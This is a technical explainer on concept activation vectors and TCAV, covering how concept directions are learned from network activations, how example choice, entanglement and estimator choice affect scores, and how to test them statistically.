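# Concept activation vectors and the statistical testing of concept sensitivity

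## What concept activation vectors are and what question they answer

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction inside a trained neural network that represents a concept a person can name, such as stripes, the colour red or a sign of disease in a retinal scan. An analyst learns the direction from examples of the concept and then tests whether the network's score for some class depends on it. This test is called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced both in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

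The standing example for TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) is an image classifier that recognises zebras. When the network gives a photograph a high zebra score, that score may depend on the stripes or on something else that zebra photographs tend to share, such as dry grass. Accuracy figures cannot show which, because a network that relies on grass can do just as well on test photographs from the same source. Inspecting the network's internal state does not directly show which either, because that state is a long list of numbers, none of them labelled "stripes". TCAV uses those numbers to test whether the zebra score is sensitive to stripes.

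### The parts of a network that the method uses

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights set during training, and passes the results on. The list of numbers a layer produces for one input is that input's activation at that layer. If the list has 1,000 numbers, the activation is a point in 1,000-dimensional space, so each input, such as a photograph, becomes one point. The final layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, which the network then converts to a probability.

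A gradient is a list of rates of change. For the zebra logit and a given layer, it records how fast the logit would rise or fall if each number in the activation increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. These rates can be combined to estimate the effect of a small step in any direction, including one that changes all 1,000 numbers at once. The estimate is less reliable for larger steps. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes TCAV as replacing the part of the network above the chosen layer with a linear approximation that holds only near the activation in question.

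The last component is a linear classifier, one of the simplest ways to sort points into two groups. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The boundary between the groups is flat, and the weights form a vector at right angles to it. When one group contains activations for striped things and the other contains activations for random photographs, the CAV is the vector at right angles to the boundary that points to the striped side.

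The best-known evidence that a direction can represent a concept comes from language models of the early 2010s, which represented each word as a point. The step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if the space had a direction for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work on this idea, and the evidence is mixed. Many concepts behave like directions in the models where researchers have looked for them, including the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude and longitude of places. Other concepts do not, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

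In one case from the survey, researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Classifiers for "black" against "white" discs were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while those for "mine" against "yours" reached 99 percent. The network had a direction for who owned a disc, but black against white, the concept a human observer would naturally name, was slightly the wrong way to describe it.

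A linear classifier produces a vector in all of these cases, including the circular ones. As Kim and colleagues warn, it produces one even for a random set of images. A CAV alone is therefore not evidence that the network represents any concept.

### The procedure in five steps

1. Choose a set of concept examples, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of reference examples, usually photographs drawn at random. The concept examples need not come from the network's training data.
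2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activation that each photograph produces at one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, is the CAV.
4. Take photographs of zebras. For each one, calculate from the gradient how fast the zebra logit would change if the activation moved along the CAV. This rate is the sensitivity.
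5. Find the share of zebra photographs whose sensitivity is positive. This share is the TCAV score. Then repeat the procedure with other reference examples and check whether the scores differ from what chance would give.

The method does not change the network. The score is the fraction of photographs with positive sensitivity, so a score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for nine in ten zebra photographs. It does not measure how much stripes contribute to the logit.

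### Readable from a layer, or used by the output

The procedure produces two numbers that people often confuse. Step 3 gives the linear classifier's accuracy on held-out examples, which measures whether the concept can be read from the layer. Step 5 gives the TCAV score, which concerns whether the class logit depends on the concept's direction. Kim and colleagues, who report both, found that colour could be read with high accuracy at every layer of their networks, while objects and other complex concepts became easier to read in later layers. High accuracy does not show whether colour affects the zebra score.

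A network can hold information that its task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* through a controlled experiment on networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They then trained a separate classifier to tell past from present tense using the networks' internal representation of a sentence. For one typical network, the classifier was right 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy was 82.9 percent for the same kind of network trained on an equal number of pairs of mixed tense, so whether tense was useful in training made almost no difference to how well the classifier could detect it.

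Much of the information came from the word representations, which the networks inherited from earlier training on other text. When the researchers started networks from random word representations and trained them on the ordinary task, accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63 percent. These percentages may not carry over to a modern network, because the networks were small sentence encoders of a kind now out of use, and the classifier that read them was more flexible than the linear one behind a CAV. It still follows that a concept can be readable from a network that doesn't compute it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in the field, lists as a failure mode treating a concept's readability as proof that the network computes it.

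If the linear classifier in step 3 does no better than guessing, the vector it returns has little to do with stripes, yet steps 4 and 5 will still produce a score from it. A high TCAV score is therefore meaningful only if the classifier can detect the concept in the network's activations.

Researchers disagree about how strongly the TCAV score supports the claim that a network uses a concept. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place CAVs among the methods that in general give no causal evidence about a concept's role in the computation. They would want an intervention, such as adding the direction to the activations or removing it, and then observing what the network does. TCAV partly meets this standard, because a gradient describes how the logit would respond to a small change in the activations along the direction. But the gradient describes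 only a very small change, TCAV doesn't actually make that change, and the direction may represent more than the concept it is named after.

### Origin, aims and present use

Kim and six co-authors posted their paper in 2017 and published it in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. At the time, people usually explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which mark how strongly each pixel affects the score. Kim and colleagues had two main complaints about these maps. First, each map covers a single photograph, so anyone who wants to know how a classifier treats zebras in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. If the ears are bright in one cat picture and dim in another, it is hard to say how much ears matter to the class "cat". Second, users cannot choose what a map highlights. Kim and colleagues also cited findings that some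 maps look much the same when the network's weights are random, and they ran their own user study, in which people drew wrong conclusions from the maps.

Unlike saliency maps, TCAV was designed to let the user choose a concept, even one that nobody thought of when the network was trained, and get a single number for a whole class. The network needs no retraining or modification, and the user needs little expertise in machine learning. Applied to two widely used image classifiers, the method gave some expected results, such as the importance of red for fire engines. It also gave some uncomfortable ones, such as the sensitivity of the class "apron" to the concept "female", although neither network had gender among its classes. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that this flexibility requires somebody to assemble a set of examples for every concept, and that the method works poorly on networks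 whose layers do not separate the concept well.

Most applications are still to image classifiers, in particular to convolutional networks, the type that Kim and colleagues studied. Nothing in the procedure is peculiar to images, though. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, ran it on four kinds of data:

| Data | Models | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ResNet-50, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3 and a vision transformer | Textures such as striped, zigzagged and dotted |
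| Tables | A small network that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 | Male and female, taken from a column of the table |
| Text | A BERT sentiment classifier and the language model SmolLM2 | For BERT, hand-picked positive, negative and neutral adjectives |
| Images with text | CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 | Sets of images, as for the image classifiers |

CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a caption, has no logit for the class "zebra", so Wenkmann and Garreau instead used the match between a zebra photograph and the caption "a photo of a zebra". *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) departs further from the original method. A vision-language model rates how well each image fits each concept, so the analyst doesn't have to sort the images by hand, and a linear regression on those ratings gives the CAV. All of this work requires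 access to activations and gradients, so someone who can only send queries to a commercial model cannot run the analysis.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and many tests

A TCAV score varies from run to run, so an analyst has to decide whether a score of 0.65, for example, reflects the concept or chance. The usual tool is a statistical test, which starts from a null hypothesis, the explanation the analyst hopes to rule out. In this case, the null hypothesis is that the concept's direction has no more to do with the class than a direction learned from random images. Kim and colleagues expressed this as a score of 0.5, meaning that a step along the direction raises the class's logit as often as it lowers it. Failing to rule out the null hypothesis does not prove it true, because there may have been too few runs to detect an effect.

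The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. If a coin lands heads 15 times in 20 tosses, the p-value is about 0.04, because a fair coin gives a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 4 percent of the time. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, and it doesn't measure how biased the coin might be. Similarly, with enough runs, a TCAV score that barely differs from chance can have a tiny p-value.

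The conventional threshold of 0.05 becomes unreliable when an analyst runs many tests, because on average one true null hypothesis in twenty will look significant by chance. A study of ten concepts at five layers for four classes involves 200 tests, and would yield about ten false positives if no concept mattered. In 2009 neuroscientists demonstrated the problem by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. Some regions of its brain appeared to respond, because the analysis did not correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on an untrained language model with random weights. Without a correction, several features of the model's activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold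 by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025 for 200 tests. It works only if the analyst counts every test, including unpublished ones.

### What can change between two analyses

Two analysts can ask the same question about stripes and zebras and get different answers without either making a mistake. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a practitioner may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, with the same network and concept, because the random reference examples differ. The answer can also change with the estimator, the layer and the trained model. The estimator is the rule that turns two groups of activations into a direction, and several are in use. Each layer has its own activation space and so needs its own CAV. Training the same design again on the same data from different starting weights produces a different network, which may depend on stripes to a different degree. The following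 sections discuss these four sources of variation in turn, starting with the examples.

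## Choosing the concept examples and the reference examples

The linear classifier behind a CAV learns "striped" only from two sets of photographs, so the CAV represents whatever distinguishes the concept examples from the reference examples. If the striped photographs are close-ups of fabric and the others are street scenes, the CAV may reflect close-ups as much as stripes. The analyst chooses the name "striped", and no later step corrects it if it is wrong. A score can therefore be stable from run to run and statistically significant even when it measures sensitivity to something other than the named concept.

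### Usual sizes and sources

Kim and colleagues say that concept examples can be collected by hand or taken from a dataset that already has labels for the concept. For the class "dumbbell", they collected 30 pictures of each concept with an image search engine. That was enough for "arms" to rank as more important than the other concepts they tried. This result agreed with earlier work, in which a picture generated to activate a dumbbell neuron included an arm holding the weight.

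The usual source of labelled images is Broden, which combines four image datasets and has labels for more than 1,190 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, remark that researchers have picked such datasets almost entirely because the labels exist. For each concept, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, took 50 Broden images that contain it and 50 that don't, plus 100 of each for testing. They kept only objects that appear in at least 150 images and fill at least 1 percent of the picture, which left 148 concepts. No rule fixes these sizes, and a concept that varies in appearance, such as "vehicle", may need far more than the thirty photographs that may be enough for a texture that always looks much the same.

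Researchers usually draw reference examples at random from the kind of images the network was trained on. If the examples came from somewhere else, the CAV could also reflect the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. A random set will sometimes contain the concept, but this has little effect on the CAV if it is rare. If the CAV is simply the difference between the average activations of the two groups, and a fifth of the reference examples show stripes much like those in the concept examples, the difference shrinks by a fifth but keeps its direction. A concept as common as "sky" or "person" appears in more of the reference examples, so the difference shrinks more and noise can more easily change its direction.

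### Random references or a contrasting concept

The reference examples need not be random. Kim and colleagues also describe a relative CAV, for which the analyst separates one concept from another, such as brown hair from black hair. With striped, dotted and meshed textures, the reference examples for each texture are the images of the other two. They do this because related concepts tend to have similar CAVs when each is learned against random images, which makes their scores hard to distinguish. A relative CAV also removes the influence of some incidental features of the collected images. For example, if all three sets consist of close-ups, being a close-up no longer separates the concept examples from the reference examples.

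The choice changes what the score means.

| Reference examples | What a high score for "zebra" means |
|---|---|
| Random photographs | A small step from ordinary images towards the striped examples usually raises the zebra logit |
| Dotted and meshed textures | A small step from those textures towards stripes usually raises the zebra logit |
| Images like the concept examples but without stripes | A small step from "no stripes" to "stripes", with the rest alike, usually raises the zebra logit |

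A relative score can be high for a concept that lowers the logit. With the difference of averages as the CAV, the sensitivity to "stripes rather than dots" equals the sensitivity to stripes minus the sensitivity to dots, provided both are measured against the same random images. If stripes lower the logit at a rate of 1 and dots lower it at a rate of 3, the relative sensitivity is +2. A relative score near 1 therefore ranks stripes above dots but doesn't show whether either raises the logit. Swapping the two sets reverses the CAV and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1, so low relative scores are as informative as high ones.

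Many of the scores that Kim and colleagues report, including those for stripes and zebras, are relative, so they measure a different quantity from a new score computed against random photographs.

A third option is to use images that an expert has labelled as lacking the concept. However, when Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) re-analysed a melanoma classifier in *Explaining Explainability*, CAVs for opposite findings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were similar, probably because both used the same "absent" images.

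### Entanglement

A CAV may respond to a second concept as well as to the one it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and define it as follows. Take a CAV v for concept A, together with the concept examples and reference examples for another concept, B. The CAV is entangled with B if

a · v > r · v

for every activation a from an example of B and every activation r from a reference example for B. The product a · v measures how far an activation lies along the CAV, so the condition means that the CAV for A separates B from its reference examples without a single error. Real data rarely meet so strict a condition. In practice the two groups of products form overlapping distributions, and the analyst checks whether the one for B is shifted upwards.

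A matrix of cosine similarities gives a quicker overview. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Nicolson and colleagues trained 30 CAVs for each concept, each against a different random reference set. Each cell of the matrix holds the average similarity between the CAVs of two concepts, leaving out pairs that share a reference set. The diagonal shows how similar the CAVs for one concept are to each other, which is the baseline for comparing the other values in that row.

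They tried this on Elements, a synthetic set of images of coloured and textured shapes in which they could decide which properties occur together. They trained a network on each of three versions:

- In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and the matrix showed no positive association between "red" and "triangle".
- In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also have other colours. A small positive similarity appeared.
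- In the third, red and triangular always occurred together. The similarity between the two concepts came close to that of each concept with itself.

The CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative similarities. For example, a shape cannot be both red and blue, and the CAV for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green". A positive score for red could therefore partly reflect the absence of blue. The effect was weaker with six colours than with three, and Nicolson and colleagues doubt that it will be as clear in photographs, where few concepts divide the possibilities so cleanly.

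Entanglement also affects the score. For the class "striped triangles", the network from the first version gave high scores across several layers only for stripes and triangles, as it should. The network from the second version also gave a high score for red, although colour is not part of the class definition. Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, and a network that required red would have missed the green and blue ones. This is a good argument that the network does not require red, but a weaker one that red contributes nothing. Red guaranteed a triangle in the second version's training images, so a network could add a little to the logit for red and still classify every image correctly.

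Entanglement can come from the examples as well as from the network. A concept image for "red" in Elements contains four red shapes of the kinds that the dataset allows. In the second version these are all triangles, so the concept examples differed from the reference examples in shape as well as in colour. The network may have merged the two properties, but the examples alone would have tilted the CAV towards triangles. The same thing happens with photographs. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the CAVs most similar to the one for "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the hedge examples show a hedge beside a path or a road, which would explain the similarity. Using photographs of hedges without paths or roads might fix this, but it would not remove an association that the network itself has learned.

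### Same concept, different dataset

The best-known evidence that the source of the examples matters is from 2022, when Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same network using examples from two labelled parts of Broden, ADE20k with 19,733 images and Pascal with 10,103. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. From each set of images they learned CAVs for the same 32 concepts, all of which appear in more than 1 percent of the images.

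The CAVs worked well as detectors. Given a random pair of images, one with the concept and one without, the CAV scored the image with the concept higher 92 percent of the time for ADE20k and 88 percent for Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept were nearly at right angles. Their average cosine similarity was 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table. Among the five concepts listed individually, "ceiling" had the highest similarity, at 0.267, and "rock" was slightly negative.

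Two other kinds of explanation also changed with the dataset. A method that assigns concept labels to single neurons gave very different labels to 60 of 123 neurons; one was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A simple regression of the network's predictions on the labelled concepts explained "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with one dataset, and by playthings and roads with the other.

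Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the make-up of the two datasets is the cause. For example, dogs appear in 12 percent of the Pascal images but 0.5 percent of the ADE20k images. They recommend examples that resemble the network's training data. However, ordinary sampling variation may account for part of the low cosines, since two CAVs from separate draws of one dataset also differ. For TCAV, they also compared the vectors rather than the scores, and two quite different vectors can give the same score if they differ only in directions that do not affect the logit.

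Later work has narrowed down what goes wrong. In the melanoma re-analysis, Nicolson and colleagues found that changing only the reference examples changed the pattern of similarities between concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues removed the concept from the examples altogether. For the concept "horse", for instance, they trained an ordinary classifier, collected 50 photographs without horses that it misclassified as horses, and trained a second classifier to separate those photographs from the original reference examples. On held-out images, the classifiers trained without the concept detected the 148 concepts with an average accuracy of 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary classifiers and 50 percent for guessing.

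The CAVs from the two classifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that are often in the same room. Some of the 0.62 arises because the impostor photographs were selected for their resemblance to the first CAV. This selection less easily explains the 74 percent. Much of what a CAV for an object detects in photographs like these seems to be the object's usual surroundings.

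### Confounding by composition

Bird photographs show the same problem clearly, with species, which can be counted, in place of surroundings. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, used a public collection of bird photographs labelled for attributes such as colours and markings. An attribute is common in some species and rare in others, so if an analyst compares all the birds with a yellow belly with all the birds without one, the two groups also differ in species.

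Simple algebra shows how this enters the CAV, again taken as a difference of averages. For each species k, let aₖ be the average activation of its birds with the attribute and bₖ the average of those without. Let pₖ be the species' share of the concept examples and qₖ its share of the reference examples. The pooled direction is then

Σ pₖaₖ − Σ qₖbₖ = Σ pₖ(aₖ − bₖ) + Σ (pₖ − qₖ)bₖ

The first sum on the right contains the contrasts within each species, which are what the analyst wants. The second contains only birds without the attribute, and it is zero if every species has the same share in both sets. Suppose goldfinches supply 90 percent of the yellow-bellied examples and 10 percent of the others, and sparrows supply the rest. The second sum is then 0.8 times the step from a sparrow without a yellow belly to a goldfinch without one. That step will probably raise the goldfinch logit whether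 or not the network uses belly color.

Schnoor and colleagues measured the effect with two benchmark directions, which they call references. The pooled direction is the difference between all birds with the attribute and all birds without it. The species-balanced direction is the equally weighted average of the differences within each species. They computed both for ten attributes and ten bird classes, with three network seeds. The share of a class's images with positive sensitivity often differed considerably between the two directions. They say only that the pooled direction "may partly reflect" species composition and that balancing reduces this source of confounding.

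More data does not remove the gap between the pooled direction and the balanced one, because the shares pₖ and qₖ settle at fixed values as the number of examples grows, and the second sum settles with them. Schnoor and colleagues saw this when they compared scores from samples of 40, 160 and 400 examples with the species-balanced benchmark. As the samples grew, the scores varied less from draw to draw, but for some scoring methods the error rose modestly because this gap was easier to see with less noise. Their own method, which replaces the count of positive sensitivities with a graded version, does not remove the gap either.

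The right direction depends on the question. The balanced direction suits the question of whether a yellow belly matters among birds that are otherwise alike, while the pooled direction suits the looser question of whether the network responds to whatever goes with yellow bellies in this collection. A drawback of balancing is that it excludes any species whose birds all have the attribute, because there are no birds of that species without it for comparison.

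### Position in the image

Examples can also differ in where the concept appears. In most layers of a convolutional network, an activation is a grid with a list of numbers at each position, and each position corresponds roughly to a part of the image. TCAV flattens the grid into one long list, so each number in the CAV belongs to a particular part of the image. If the stripes in the concept examples are always on the left, the CAV will be large on the left and close to zero on the right, so the gradient on the right will hardly affect the sensitivity.

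Nicolson and colleagues call such a CAV spatially dependent. By their definition, every activation from an image with the concept in one place lies further along the CAV than every activation from an image with the concept in the other place. They reshape the CAV into its original grid and map the length of the part of the vector at each position. Averaged over 30 runs, this heat map is nearly uniform if the concept can appear anywhere in the example images, and uneven if it appears more in some positions than in others. A CAV from a single run can be uneven by chance, in a pattern that depends on its reference examples.

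In a network trained to recognise classes such as "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left gave high scores for that class, but CAVs for the same concepts on the right often gave scores no different from those of random images. An analyst whose examples had stripes on the right could have concluded that stripes do not matter to the class. Objects in ImageNet photographs cannot be moved, so Nicolson and colleagues greyed out either the middle or the edges of the examples. For some classes, including the anemone fish, the two versions of a concept gave scores on opposite sides of the chance level. The effect was weaker in a preliminary test on a vision transformer, a type of network without built-in convolutions.

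Researchers can deliberately train two CAVs on examples that differ only in the concept's position, to test whether the network treats the concept the same way wherever it appears.

### Building and checking the two sets

A sensible start is to define the concept and then list everything else the concept examples have in common, such as source, background, framing and position. The CAV may represent any of these instead of the concept, and the best remedy is to choose reference examples that share them too. This is fairly easy for text. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a study of concepts in language models, describes a procedure in which one copy of a model writes passages that show a concept, such as ambition, and another copy writes passages that lack it. Both copies work from the same definition, and the researchers change the prescribed context every five examples, so that neither structure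 nor subject reveals the label. For photographs, the nearest equivalent is to draw both sets from the same source and, where possible, to use the same scenes with and without the concept.

If the data have known groups, such as species, hospitals or cameras, the analyst can take equal numbers of concept and reference examples from each group. Random horizontal and vertical flips even out differences in position, but they are unsuitable for concepts that flipping destroys, such as printed text.

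Some concepts are a poor choice even when the examples are good. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many concepts in Broden are harder to learn from a network's activations than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" consisted of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all harder to detect than the bathroom itself. A network is unlikely to recognise the room through parts it detects less well. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using only concepts that are easy to learn.

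Once a CAV exists, four checks test whether its name fits:

1. Sort images that played no part in training by their similarity to the CAV. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes. It is worth looking at the middle of the ranking as well as the ends, since extreme images can give a flattering picture.
2. Look at the false positives, meaning the images without the concept that the classifier puts on the concept side. If most of the impostors for "striped" show grassland, the CAV has a grassland problem. Training a second CAV on the impostors, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did, shows how much of the accuracy survives without any stripes.
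3. Compute the cosine matrix with the suspected rivals included. For zebras that means CAVs for grass and for close-ups, beside those for other textures. An unexpectedly high similarity is a reason to go back to the photographs.
4. Rebuild both sets from a second source and compute the score again. If the two scores disagree, the result belongs to one collection of photographs and should be reported with its name attached.

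## Learning the concept direction and checking it

After choosing the examples, the analyst uses an estimator to turn the two groups of activations into a direction. Different estimators can produce considerably different CAVs from the same photographs. Some find the direction that best separates the two groups, and others find the direction in which activations move, on average, when the concept appears. TCAV measures the effect of a small step towards the concept, so it requires the direction of movement, but its traditional estimator finds the direction that best separates the groups.

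In the formulas below, zᵢ is the activation of example i and tᵢ is its label, +1 for a concept example and −1 for a reference example. A linear classifier with weight vector w and offset b assigns example i to the concept when w · zᵢ + b is positive. The CAV is w, usually scaled to length 1.

### Support vector machines and logistic regression

Most analysts use a linear support vector machine, which minimises

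average of max(0, 1 − tᵢ(w · zᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖²

The first term is zero for an example far enough on the correct side of the boundary, and it grows as the example falls short of that. The second term keeps the weights small, with a strength λ that the analyst sets. Together they favour a boundary with a wide margin. Examples beyond the margin have no effect, so the CAV depends only on the others, called support vectors. These could in principle be a few examples near the boundary, but in a real layer they are most of the examples. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, trained such classifiers for 40 concepts in seven image networks, using 50 concept images and 50 random images per classifier. Depending on the network, 52 to 88 percent of the concept images and 79 to nearly 100 percent of the random ones were support vectors.

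The original TCAV software trains the classifier by stochastic gradient descent, which takes the examples in random order and adjusts w slightly after each one. The result depends on that order and on when training stops. Martin's Cambridge master's thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), reports "surprisingly different CAVs" from the same data with different random seeds. At a late layer of the image classifier Inception v3, 100 scores for stripes and zebras had a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.28. When Martin built each CAV by averaging 100 classifiers with different seeds, the standard deviation fell to 0.17, so a substantial part of the spread came from the optimiser. An exact solver removes this source of variation. Its running time grows with the number of dimensions times the square of the number of examples, which Martin found quite manageable for sets of this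 size.

Logistic regression uses a smoother penalty for errors and minimises

average of log(1 + exp(−tᵢ(w · zᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

A common variant replaces ‖w‖² with the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Some penalty is advisable, because a flat boundary can almost always separate 100 examples in a space of 100,000 dimensions, however they are labelled. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found perfect separation of the training examples for all 148 of their concepts. When the examples are perfectly separable, the unpenalised formula has no minimum, since larger weights always improve the fit. Many directions then separate the examples equally well, and the result depends on the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent tends towards the widest margin, as in a support vector machine, while Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts its step sizes, produces noticeably different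 weights. A published CAV is therefore hard to reproduce unless the authors state both the penalty and the optimiser.

### Difference of means and FastCAV

The simplest estimator is the difference of averages that the previous section used in its examples:

v = (average of the concept activations) − (average of the reference activations)

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call this PatternCAV and derive it by predicting the activation from the label, the reverse of what a classifier does. They choose v and a constant vector c to minimise the sum of ‖zᵢ − tᵢv − c‖². This splits into a separate regression for each coordinate, and the solution points along the difference of the two averages. The method has no penalty to tune and no random seed, and it requires one pass through the data.

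FastCAV subtracts the mean of all the examples, concept and reference together, from the mean of the concept examples. With n concept examples and N reference examples, the result is N/(n + N) times the difference between the concept and reference means, so FastCAV and PatternCAV are the same vector once scaled to length 1. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Concept Activation Vectors*. They add that if the two sets are equal in size, ridge regression (a least-squares fit to the labels with a penalty on ‖w‖²) approaches the same direction as the penalty grows. They also show how an adversary could construct a CAV that gives misleading scores.

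The main attraction of FastCAV is speed. Schmalwasser and colleagues timed it against a support vector machine on eight image networks, using 60 concept images and 60 random ones for each CAV. At the layer before classification, FastCAV cut the time for one CAV from 13.8 to 0.3 seconds in ResNet-50 and from 252 to 6 seconds in EVA-02, a large vision transformer. On average, it was 46.4 times faster. This matters because testing 48 textures with 30 reference sets at five layers already requires 7,200 CAVs, and for the network with the largest activations the support vector machine exceeded a limit of four days. FastCAV's advantage over ridge regression is smaller. In a more limited comparison on ResNet-50, FastCAV took 0.016 seconds per CAV, ridge regression 0.31 and the support vector machine 2.9.

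The faster method detects concepts about as well as the support vector machine. Its held-out accuracy, averaged over concepts and layers, was within three percentage points of the support vector machine's in every network where both methods finished, and was usually higher. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of CAV averaged 0.81 to 0.90. When Schmalwasser and colleagues computed TCAV scores for ladybirds in an older network, both methods ranked dots and stripes above zigzags, especially in later layers.

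### Why the best separator can point the wrong way

A worked example shows how separation and movement come apart. Suppose a layer produces only two numbers:

first number = 2 × stripes + brightness + noise

second number = brightness + noise

Here "stripes" is 1 for a striped photograph and 0 for any other. Brightness has a variance of 1 and the same distribution whether or not the photograph is striped. The two noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 0.25.

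Stripes change only the first number, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). The difference of means recovers this direction because brightness averages out. A classifier can separate the groups better by using the second number to cancel the brightness in the first. Fisher's discriminant gives the best weights, Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix within a group. Each number has a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and their covariance is 1, so the weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). This vector is 39 degrees from the concept's direction.

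The group averages are 2 apart along both the concept's direction, (1, 0), and the classifier's weights, (1, −0.8), which give a large negative weight to a number that stripes do not affect. The variance within a group is 1.25 along the concept's direction but only 0.45 along the classifier's weights. If brightness and noise follow normal distributions, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies 81 percent of photographs correctly with the concept's direction and 93 percent with the classifier's weights.

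This can make a TCAV score seriously misleading. If the zebra logit equals the second number, stripes have no influence on it, and the sensitivity along (1, 0) is correctly zero. Along (1, −0.8), however, the sensitivity is negative for every photograph, which gives a TCAV score of 0 and wrongly suggests that stripes consistently count against "zebra".

Haufe and colleagues distinguished filters from patterns in brain imaging, and Pahde and colleagues applied the distinction to CAVs. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal, and a pattern is the change that the signal makes to the measurements. The two coincide when the remaining variation is uncorrelated and equally large in every direction. Neural activations rarely satisfy this condition, which is also the main one under which Schmalwasser and colleagues show that FastCAV agrees with Fisher's discriminant.

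The full Fisher formula doesn't help much in practice, because a hundred examples are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix with hundreds of thousands of rows. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' comparison, its accuracy on ResNet-50 was 72 percent, compared with 89 percent for FastCAV, although it was the best method on one small vision transformer.

The difference of means still needs well-matched groups, as the bird photographs in the previous section showed. If the striped photographs here were brighter by 1, the difference would be (3, 1), and the concept direction would include brightness.

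### Experiments with a known direction

To test which estimator comes closer to the concept, Pahde and colleagues used images in which they controlled the concept. They added timestamps to 1 percent of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs and brightened 20 percent of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as the wings, while the other parts varied at random. For each image, they made a second version that differed only in the concept and took the difference between the network's activations on the two versions as the true direction for that image.

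The difference of means was closer to the true directions than the support vector machine's direction was in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets. The support vector machine separated the groups better, as the theory predicts. Some of the gap came from the scale of the activations. Multiplying one coordinate of the activations by 1,000 multiplies the concept's effect on that coordinate by 1,000, but divides the corresponding weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by 1,000. Rescaling the activations first brought the classifiers' directions closer to the true ones, but the difference of means was still closer.

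This benchmark somewhat favours the difference of means, because averaging the differences between images paired to match in everything but the concept also gives a kind of difference of means. It is still the natural meaning of "what changes when the concept appears". It is harder to tell whether the result carries over to ordinary photographs, where no one can add a concept and leave everything else unchanged, and where concepts tend to appear in particular surroundings.

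The TCAV scores also favor the difference of means. Each bird class depends on its defining part, so the score for that part should be far from 0.5. The difference of means reached the maximum distance of 0.5 in all three networks tested. Classifier-based CAVs reached it in ResNet-18 but fell short in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. For some images, the sensitivity to a wing was negative because noise elsewhere in the picture outweighed the wing. However, the distance is the same for a score of 0, which would be wrong, as for a score of 1.

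Pahde and colleagues also used CAVs to train networks to stop relying on an artefact, by penalising any sensitivity to its direction. Before the correction, an attribution method traced 62 percent of the evidence for VGG16's decisions on timestamped images to the timestamp. Using the difference of means to compute the direction reduced this to 26 percent, while using four kinds of classifier left it between 54 and 60. In ResNet-18, however, the difference of means lowered accuracy on clean images from 84 to 76 percent, compared with 82 for the support vector machine. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifiers for applications that only need to detect whether a concept is present.

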